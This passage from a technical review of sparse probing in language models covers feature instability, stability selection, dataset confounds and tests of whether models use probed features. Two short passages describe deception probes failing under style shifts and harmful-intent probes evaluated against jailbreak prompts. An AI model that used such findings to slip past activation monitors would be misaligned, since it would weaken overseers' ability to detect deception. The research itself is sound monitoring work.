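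For very small subsets the correction hardly matters. Two random sets of five from 16,384 neurons share 0.0015 neurons on average.

Two probes can have a low index even when they use much the same information. Suppose 100 units form ten groups of ten near-copies, and each search picks one unit at random from every group. Two searches pick the same unit from a given group one time in ten, so they share one unit on average, the same as if each had picked ten units at random from all 100. The index is therefore 0 on average, even though the two probes would make almost the same predictions.

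### New samples

Cancer researchers met this problem about twenty years ago. Several groups had published lists of genes whose activity in a breast tumor predicted how the patient would fare. The lists predicted well but had almost no genes in common. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, tested whether differences between laboratories and patient groups fully explained the lack of overlap. They used one dataset and one method, and varied only the patients used to select the genes. The list changed greatly, and many different lists predicted about equally well.

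They gave three reasons. Many genes correlate with survival, the correlations differ little in strength, and each varies a lot between sets of patients. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) later estimated that two such lists would need several thousand patients to overlap by half.

Epigenetic clocks behave similarly. Mei and colleagues removed the sites one clock used and trained another that was nearly as accurate. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's top feature for predicting GPT-2's mistakes also changed with each new set of prompts.

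*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines how much the important neurons vary between examples of the same task. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers kept the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets typically made up only about 4% of each set. That is still far above chance, since practically no neurons would recur that often in random sets. For attention heads and whole MLP layers, the figure was 78 to 89%, depending on how the researchers estimated the effects. These results are for circuits rather than probes, but they suggest that a list of neurons can depend heavily on which examples were used to select it.

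### Stability selection

A researcher can use this variation to decide which units to keep. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed repeating the search on many random parts of the data and keeping the units that it selects most often. It usually works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run a selection method, such as the lasso, on that half.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and record how often each unit is selected. This share is the unit's selection probability.
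4. Keep the units whose selection probability exceeds a cut-off π.

According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 and claim that the exact value has little influence. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) explains that if the researcher tries several penalty strengths, a unit needs to pass the cut-off at only one of them.

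The method also limits the expected number of false discoveries, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here q is the average number of units that one run selects. If each run selects 50 of 16,384 neurons and the cut-off is 0.75, the limit is 2,500 / (0.5 × 16,384), or about 0.3 false discoveries. The proof assumes that the search is equally likely to pick any irrelevant unit, which is doubtful for neurons that differ greatly in how often they are active. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) notes that the original limit applies to an idealized version of the subsampling. It proposes splitting the data into two halves and selecting features on each half. The limit for this variant holds with any number of splits.

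### Five sites for gestational age

Haftorn, Romanowska and colleagues (2023), in *Stability selection enhances feature selection and enables accurate prediction of gestational age*, applied the method to epigenetic clocks for newborns. Gestational age is the length of the pregnancy at birth. Three existing clocks each estimated it from between 86 and 176 of the sites in their data. One pair of clocks had 11 sites in common, another pair had two, and the third pair had none.

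They had methylation levels at 769,139 sites in umbilical cord blood from 2,138 newborns. They ran the lasso on 1,000 random halves of the newborns and kept the sites it selected in at least 73% of the runs. Only 24 sites passed, including 18 of the 176 in a clock that some of the same researchers had built earlier from 755 of these newborns, and none of the 140 in a clock built from other data.

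Haftorn and colleagues say that this cut-off allows two false discoveries on average, but the formula they print gives only about one, so they were stricter than necessary. The exact limit is uncertain anyway, because they measured q on shuffled ages instead of the real ones.

To build a new clock, they repeated the selection on 80% of the newborns with a stricter limit, which left 15 sites. They then tested clocks of different sizes on the other 20%:

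| Sites | R² | Median error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 4.3 |

The researchers chose five sites, which a hospital could measure much more cheaply than a hundred. They made that choice after seeing the test results, so the reported performance may be slightly too high. Even so, five sites did about as well as an earlier clock that used 96 sites and had an R² of 0.66 in its own study.

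Haftorn and colleagues conclude that most sites in the older clocks are dispensable, because their links to gestational age vary or because they merely accompany sites linked to it. But a dispensable site can still be relevant. If five sites are near-copies and the lasso picks one at random in each run, each has a selection probability of 0.2. All five then fail the cut-off, even though every run selects one of them. Haftorn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss highly correlated sites. A researcher could avoid this by grouping near-copies first and counting how often each group is selected.

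### The same SAE, trained again

Probes on SAE features have another source of instability, because the features come from a training run that starts with random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets those weights.

Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs of about 32,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs of 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in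 any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher probing for that property might find an excellent single feature with one seed but no comparable feature with a different seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap between runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using different seeds. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 42% may come partly from a looser test, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They also used a different model and a smaller dictionary,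 and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. But these effects were averaged over ordinary text, and a feature that hardly matters there could still be the one a researcher needs to detect something rare.

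The directions of the unstable features change from run to run, but together they span roughly the same part of the activation space each time. Two SAEs can represent the same plane with different directions, just as you can give a location by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Those 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. Features sharing a plane could plausibly explain some of the instability in real SAEs, but the researchers don't claim that this explains every case.

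Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but that share leveled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the L1 penalty were much more stable, with 81% of features stable and almost none unstable, but they explained less of the variance (0.83 compared with 0.89). On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although many features still had good descriptions. Retraining can therefore reveal a problem that isn't apparent from the descriptions.

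### More data and larger dictionaries

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal features here either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. One-feature probes were about equally accurate with all of them, and sometimes better with less data. But few features had close matches in the larger run. The table shows the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's test, for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B:

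| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the amount of data without a comparison between two runs that both used 500 million tokens. A looser test, which requires only that the encoder and decoder directions have the same partner, gives 67% for BatchTopK with 5 million tokens. That figure probably overstates how consistent the SAEs are. In one pair from the ReLU design that passed the looser test, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

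The size of the dictionary changes the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while others made it worse because they repeated information it already had. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these was a feature for "make sure", whose closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

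Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A large SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single feature. Training favors the combined features because using one feature instead of two is sparser.

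With the small dictionary, a probe for "blue" needs only one feature, which detects every blue object. With the large one, the best single feature detects only blue squares. If the shapes are equally common, its recall is one third and its AUC is 0.67. A perfect probe needs three features. The number of features that encode "blue" therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the network.

To test for such combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 features. The new SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many of the splits must be incomplete. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for everything, and recommend trying several for each task.

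### The same meaning in different words

Even if a probe keeps the same features, it can also fail when rewording the text turns those features off. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase, which they call the feature's sensitivity. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input.

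For GPT-2, features that were active at least half the time nearly always survived rewording. Rare features, active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, often did not. When Huang and colleagues increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.585. They then varied the two settings separately, and the size of the dictionary made almost no difference. The number of active features did:

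| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a crowded cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A cut-off counts as crowded here if the last feature inside it and the first outside it have almost the same score, so a slight change in wording can swap them. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, just inside the cut-off, fell to 155th on a paraphrase. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

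Raising k reduced the reconstruction error, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better with more active features. But Paulo and Belrose found that a higher k also made features less consistent across seeds, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. So the setting that improves accuracy seems to make individual features less dependable.

Huang and colleagues propose a fix called pairwise rank stabilization. They also train the SAE on pairs of paraphrases, penalizing it when a feature active on the first text does not score clearly higher on the second than the features just below the cut-off. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points for a Qwen model, and there was none for Gemma-2-9B, where fewer features scored close to the cut-off.

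Most of the improvement could come from features becoming harder to switch off in general, which would make it less useful than it looks. Across all active features, the share that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the gap between true and mismatched paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so the share that stayed active on a mismatched paraphrase must have risen by about 0.055. Switching off is also not always a failure, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

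### Does instability matter?

A probe usually predicts about equally well whichever of several near-copies of a feature it uses. Once a researcher has chosen the features and fitted the weights, the probe stays the same, and the researcher can test how well it works on held-out data. The breast-cancer lists could all help doctors even though they contained different genes.

However, two features that are interchangeable in the training data may behave differently elsewhere. One might respond to "living room" only in English and the other in several languages, and a researcher couldn't tell them apart using only English examples. If a search keeps switching between such features, the data don't contain enough information to choose, and the researcher should look for examples on which the features behave differently.

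Instability matters much more for explanations. A statement such as "these five features represent French" implies that another search would find them again. If it finds five others, the researcher can still claim that French is readable from a few features, but not that these five have a special role. Instability also matters to someone who wants to change a model's behavior by editing the selected features, because unedited near-copies could preserve the old behavior. Stability alone doesn't show that a feature represents French, because a stable feature can still track a topic instead of the language.

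### When an average is better

If a search keeps choosing different members of one group, it often makes sense to average the group. Suppose m units all have a difference δ between their class means, and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Their average separates the classes by

D = δ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With δ = 2, one unit has an AUC of 0.92. Averaging ten units raises it to 0.99 if ρ is 0.3, but only to 0.93 if ρ is 0.95. Averaging near-copies therefore barely improves accuracy, but the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Averaging also helps when text is reworded, because a paraphrase is less likely to switch off all ten features than a single one.

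Gerasimov and colleagues' results support reading unstable SAE features as a group, because the space the features span is more reproducible than any single feature. Averaging the features requires their signs and scales to match, and a small regression on the whole group can handle that.

An average is a poor choice when one unit carries most of the signal, as with the neuron for French, because the weaker units mainly add noise. It is also harder to measure and inspect than a small subset.

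## Does the subset read the property or something correlated with it?

A feature can do well on held-out data, beat shuffled labels and turn up in every repeated search, yet respond to a confound instead of the property. A confound is anything else that varies with the property in the researcher's data. In one dataset, for example, AI-written texts end in a full stop more often than human ones do, so a feature for punctuation seems to detect AI writing. More data from the same source won't expose the problem, so the researcher has to test the feature on a different kind of data or look closely at what activates it.

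### Choosing the negative examples

Training a probe means finding whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negatives matter as much as the positives. In the politician example from Gurnee and colleagues, the search could land on a neuron for politics in general or on one for people of any kind. Suppose a model has three perfect neurons: one for politicians' names, one for political content of any kind (including phrases such as "The Democratic Party") and one for people's names. Each is active on every politician's name, so its AUC is

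AUC = 1 − s/2

where s is the share of negative examples that also activate it and so tie with the positives.

| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Political neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words (2% political, 2% names) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Names of other people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Political phrases without names | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half names, half political phrases | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

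With random words as the negatives, all three neurons look almost perfect. With either of the harder sets alone, one of the wrong neurons ties with the politician neuron, which has a clear lead only when the sets are mixed. Even the mixture rules out only the alternatives the researcher thought of. If all the politicians' names came from news articles and all the negatives from an encyclopedia, a neuron that detects news text would also score well.

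Gurnee and colleagues' negative examples for "social security" were hard in this way, because each contained one of the two words. But they included no unrelated phrases, so the best neurons could score almost perfectly while also responding to many unrelated phrases.

A neuron can also score well on a random sample of negatives because the negatives that activate it are rare. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that responds to the titles of scientific papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Both can be true when titles are a small share of the text. Suppose a neuron is active on every title token and on 1% of all other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, its precision is 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. But a million tokens of scientific text might contain only 5,000 title tokens, and the neuron would also be active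 on 9,950 others, so titles would account for about a third of its activations.

In the real case, the neuron's other activations were on section titles. The neuron probably responds to titles of any kind, which is a sensible category for a model to represent but broader than the label. A test set with section titles among the negatives would have made this obvious.

A neuron can respond to words outside a grammatical category or miss some of the words in it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers found a neuron that was active on every passive verb, but also on neighboring prepositions and some past participles. Another was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, whatever label the probe uses.

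### Full stops, numbers and text length

Kantamneni and colleagues found several features that seem to have succeeded because of how the data was assembled. In one task, a single SAE feature distinguished human texts from ChatGPT-3.5 texts with an AUC of 0.82. The feature was automatically labeled as relating to statistical data and measurements, but it was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes used only the activations at the last token. When the researchers checked that token in every text, they found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space.

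A confound doesn't have to be perfect to produce a good score. Suppose that 90% of AI texts and 20% of human texts end in a full stop, and that a feature detects only this. If you draw one text of each kind, the AI text has the full stop and the human text doesn't with probability 0.9 × 0.8. They tie if both have one or neither does. So

AUC = 0.9 × 0.8 + (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85

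If the researcher balances the texts so that half of each kind end in a full stop, the AUC falls to 0.5.

Another task was to identify newspaper headlines from Barack Obama's presidency. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.78, and its label describes strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious, but the evidence here is weaker because it rests on an automatic label, and the label for the punctuation feature was wrong. Numbers in headlines may also include years, which would be a real clue to the date, though a feature like this would still miss Obama-era headlines without numbers.

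The researchers' clearest warning sign may be a single feature that was the best at recognizing each of three categories of news story, with an AUC of about 0.99 every time. It also scored 1.00 on a task about whether a text was short. A feature gives only one number per text, and one number could not pick out three different topics from the same texts that accurately. The researchers attribute the feature's success to text length, which must have differed between the positive and negative examples. When one feature ranks first for several unrelated properties, the datasets are worth checking for something they have in common.

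Whether a correlate is a problem depends on how someone will use the probe. The best feature for detecting fake news, which had an AUC of 0.97, was labeled as relating to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations. Kantamneni and colleagues call this feature clever. It could help sort more articles from the same sources, but it would probably miss an invented sports result and might flag an accurate report about a conspiracy theory.

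### Features that are too narrow

The "living room" feature responds to living rooms, but mainly in English. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The features for punctuation and numbers failed differently, because they respond to something else entirely.

The two kinds of failure produce different errors. A punctuation feature flags human texts that end in a full stop and misses AI texts that don't. A feature that is too narrow misses positive examples but doesn't systematically flag negative ones. If it catches a share r of the positives and never responds to a negative, its AUC is (1 + r)/2, so a feature that caught only 28% of the positives would score 0.64.

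Narrow features and confounds also need different solutions. A researcher can combine a narrow feature with others that cover the cases it misses, such as features for the same phrase in French and German. Adding features for the property won't remove a confound's influence as long as the probe still uses the confound.

### Matched and crossed test sets

The most direct way to test for a suspected confound is to use a dataset in which it isn't correlated with the property. A matched set pairs each positive example with a negative one that is the same in other respects. For example, an AI text could be paired with a human text that has the same topic, length and ending. A crossed set contains every combination of the property and the confound. Here it would contain equal numbers of AI and human texts, with half of each ending in a full stop.

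A crossed set is especially informative when a probe uses the property and the confound together. Suppose a second feature responds to the writing style of AI. Its activations follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the class means differ by 1 however the text ends. Logistic regression on the original data would give this feature a weight of 1 and the full-stop detector a weight of about 3.6. The table shows the AUC of each feature alone and of both together:

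| Share ending in a full stop (AI / human) | Full-stop detector | Style feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20%, as in training | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 50% / 50%, crossed | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 20% / 90%, reversed | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The probe on both features looks best on data like the training data. On the crossed set, it does worse than the style feature alone because its large weight on full stops adds only noise. Its AUC is 0.76 when calculated separately for texts with and without a final full stop, since the full-stop detector adds the same amount to every score within each group. The probe therefore contains real information about AI writing, but depends heavily on the confound when comparing texts with different endings.

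Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar idea to train and test probes for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A simple dataset of harmful and harmless requests wouldn't show whether a probe detects intent or just alarming words, so they added harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. They also added harmless tasks that contain the text of harmful requests, such as counting the words in that text. A probe for alarming words would wrongly flag these. For the shifted test set, they used other source datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

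Even so, their original data contained confounds that this design didn't address. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The researchers noticed these differences by inspecting SAE features and made the formatting uniform before comparing probes.

Because tests under distribution shift change many things at once, they can reveal confounds that nobody suspected. Kantamneni and colleagues translated some test sets, and in others altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. But a fall in AUC on such a set doesn't identify the cause. The probe may have used a confound or a narrow feature, or the new texts may be harder. Running a dense probe on the same texts helps test the last possibility, since a high score shows that the activations still contain the information.

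### Why the strongest activations mislead

Researchers often interpret a feature by reading the few texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the resulting interpretation can depend on the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

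To find out how common this was, they put together sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction, and some were random samples. Two annotators read each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the random samples. A random direction has no special role in the model, so an obvious pattern among the top ten sentences is very weak evidence that a neuron has one. (These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's output, not units of an MLP layer, for which the comparison might be less bleak.)

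Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together and therefore alike. Each collection of text occupies a different region of the activation space, so a different group of similar sentences ranks highest in each. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then used the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups and counted how often each common token appeared in each group. If a neuron responds to a concept, related tokens should become steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, 1.7% of neuron and token pairs would show such a trend. In any single collection, 23 to 30% of the pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four collections. That is still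 far more than chance would produce in all four, so some directions seem to have a consistent meaning, but most of the trends are not consistent across collections.

Their main advice is to test an interpretation on several datasets. For a sparse probe, it also makes sense to read examples from every activation level, including zero, where the "living room" feature's failures on French texts would appear.

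### Does using fewer features help?

The full-stop example suggests that a probe with only a few meaningful features can be more vulnerable to confounds than a dense probe, although researchers hoped for the opposite. A search for the best single feature would choose the full-stop detector, because its AUC of 0.85 beats the style feature's 0.76. If the network had ten independent style features, each as good as the first, a dense probe could use all ten along with the full-stop detector. Its AUC would be 0.97 on the crossed set and 0.94 on the reversed one, compared with 0.50 and 0.15 for the full-stop detector alone. The dense probe also relies on the confound, but the ten style features outweigh it.

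Sparsity does have an advantage if a person inspects the probe. Someone who sees that it consists of a full-stop detector can exclude that feature and search again. They would have trouble noticing that a dense probe with thousands of weights relied on full stops.

The experiments so far favor redundancy. In tests by Smith and colleagues, dense probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the shifted test set. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features fit it and did well on ordinary test data, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

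Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse under shift, so some of this loss came from the SAE rather than from using few features. The researchers note that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE features to help clean the data and the dense probes benefited from the cleaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model, instead of a human inspector, rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top one helped slightly on two of three datasets. On the third, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, AUC almost certainly fell, although the paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077. They conclude in the next sentence that the task needs all eight features, and their appendix lists it as the case where removal failed.

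The labels were also a poor guide to which features would keep working on the French texts. A feature labeled as laboratory equipment ranked last of the eight for "living room" but had the highest AUC on the French texts, at 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the living room feature. A feature labeled as technical terms from computing and engineering scored 0.92 on English validation texts but only 0.45 on the French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the labels may need improvement or that the French test set may have a confound of its own.

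In a discussion of the Google DeepMind results, the researcher Sam Marks argued that these tests of sparse probes miss the point. Even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalize better, because a probe that relies on few concepts can still rely on the wrong ones. He thinks a fairer test is to have a person use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this to remove the influence of gender from a classifier, without labeled data that isolated gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. His argument seems right in principle, but the strongest evidence for it would be success with a confound that no simple change to the text can remove.

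SAE features may be more useful for finding confounds than for making final predictions. Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, expect that their method for inspecting dense probes would miss a confound that was only the second or third most important signal. A researcher could use a sparse probe to look for confounds, correct the data and then train a dense probe, roughly as Smith and colleagues did.

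### New styles and new combinations

Dense probes can also fail badly under distribution shift. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested them on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes separated honest from deceptive text almost perfectly on clean data, but when the writing style changed, the probe on the largest model did no better than chance. Probes on larger models were more vulnerable. Training on a variety of styles raised the average AUC on unseen styles to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. The activations already contained the information, but the original training data hadn't separated it from style.

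How researchers produce the two classes matters just as much. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of contrasting instructions. The choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

A probe can also fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace this to superposition. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, with French at (1, 0), politics at (0, 1) and sport at (−0.8, −0.6). A text's activation is the sum of its concepts:

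| Text | Activation (x, y) | 3x + y |
|---|---|---|
| French, politics (training) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Not French, politics and sport (training) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −2 |
| French, sport (new) | (0.2, −0.6) | 0 |

Suppose a linear probe for French has its boundary midway between the two kinds of training text, so that it classifies a text as French if 3x + y is greater than 1. It classifies all the training data correctly but misses every French text about sport. This happens because the sport direction points partly away from the French direction, and the training data had no examples of the two together. Adding French texts about sport would move the boundary and solve the problem here, but real text contains too many combinations to collect them all.

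The activation still contains the information, because French and sport are the only two concepts that can be added in positive amounts to give (0.2, −0.6). Sparse coding does this kind of search separately for each input, looking for a few dictionary entries that add up to its activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, such a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. For comparison, the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions.

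In their experiments, SAEs also failed on new combinations of concepts, even though an SAE is nonlinear too and might be expected to handle them. The main cause was that the dictionary's directions were often substantially wrong. Replacing the encoder with a separate search for each input didn't help as long as the dictionary stayed the same. With the true dictionary, the search recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations.

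Researchers have the true dictionary only for artificial data. On activations from real models, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat one common kind of SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat probing the raw activations. These results are encouraging for sparse methods. However, most of the evidence about new combinations comes from controlled experiments, and it is unclear how often this problem causes real probes to fail.

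## Does the model use the selected features?

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the selected features. To find out, researchers have to change the selected units and measure the effect on the output. The units that predict a property best are often not the ones that affect the output most. These experiments are easy to misread, because a model may perform just as well after losing a unit it normally uses, and may fail after losing almost any large set of units.

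### How information can be readable but unused

Suppose the residual stream has a direction v whose strength is 1 on French text and 0 on other text. A probe along v identifies French perfectly. When the text switches to French, the input to a later neuron with weights u changes by u · v. If u · v is zero for everything that later reads the residual stream, removing v does not change the output.

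A selected feature can reveal the property even if the model doesn't use that feature. What an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the information may be left over from a step that only earlier layers needed. The search may also have picked a unit that is nearly identical to the one the model relies on.

### Three ways to test for use

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a constant, usually zero or the unit's average. If the model's output changes, it probably relied on the unit for those inputs. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because some units' activations are never near zero in normal operation.

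Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the RAVEL benchmark. Researchers ask the model which country Paris is in, but copy in the relevant features from the same question about Tokyo. The model should now answer Japan, while its answers about the language and continent of Paris should stay the same. The model itself produced the copied values, but their combination with the other activations may be new.

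Steering raises or lowers a unit's activation while the model generates text, often far beyond its usual range. An effect outside that range shows that the unit can change the output, but not that it does so at normal values.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. Their method removes a property from the activations as follows:

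1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector that the probe reads. For a single direction w, this replaces x with x − (w · x / w · w) w.
3. Repeat with new probes until one does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, in percent. Without any removal, word prediction was about 94% accurate:

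| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
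| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe finds them far more often than chance, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when this information is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used it.

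The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence about whether the model uses the selected features. Removing 738 of 768 directions left only 30, and removing directions at random did nearly as much damage. When the researchers gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal must have deleted other information too.

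The paper also reports almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction. But raw accuracy isn't comparable across properties with such different base rates. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either result, and the number of directions removed also affects the size of the drop.

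In these tests, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than random removal did. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on both the task and the word.

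### A ranking that predicts worse but changes more

Antverg and Belinkov asked the same question about small sets of neurons. They tested multilingual BERT in 156 settings, each a combination of a language, a grammatical property and one of three layers. They ranked the neurons by their weights in a linear probe, by the greedy Gaussian search, and by the difference in class means. They gave the top neurons from each ranking to both a linear classifier and a Gaussian one. For comparison, they used each ranking in reverse and a random order.

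In almost half of the settings, every ranking beat the random order and every reversed ranking lost to it, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some of these, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best ranking. In others, the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

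The Gaussian classifier was better at memorizing which label each word usually has, which helped most with parts of speech. It failed on properties whose activations didn't fit a bell curve, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common value.

Next, the researchers changed the neurons' values and looked at the words the model predicted in English, Spanish and French. Surprisingly, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, to zero without affecting the output. When they zeroed more, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and eventually meaningless punctuation.

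Shifting the neurons toward a different grammatical value worked much better. To change a verb from present to past, for example, they set

new a_j = a_j + α_j (past mean_j − present mean_j)

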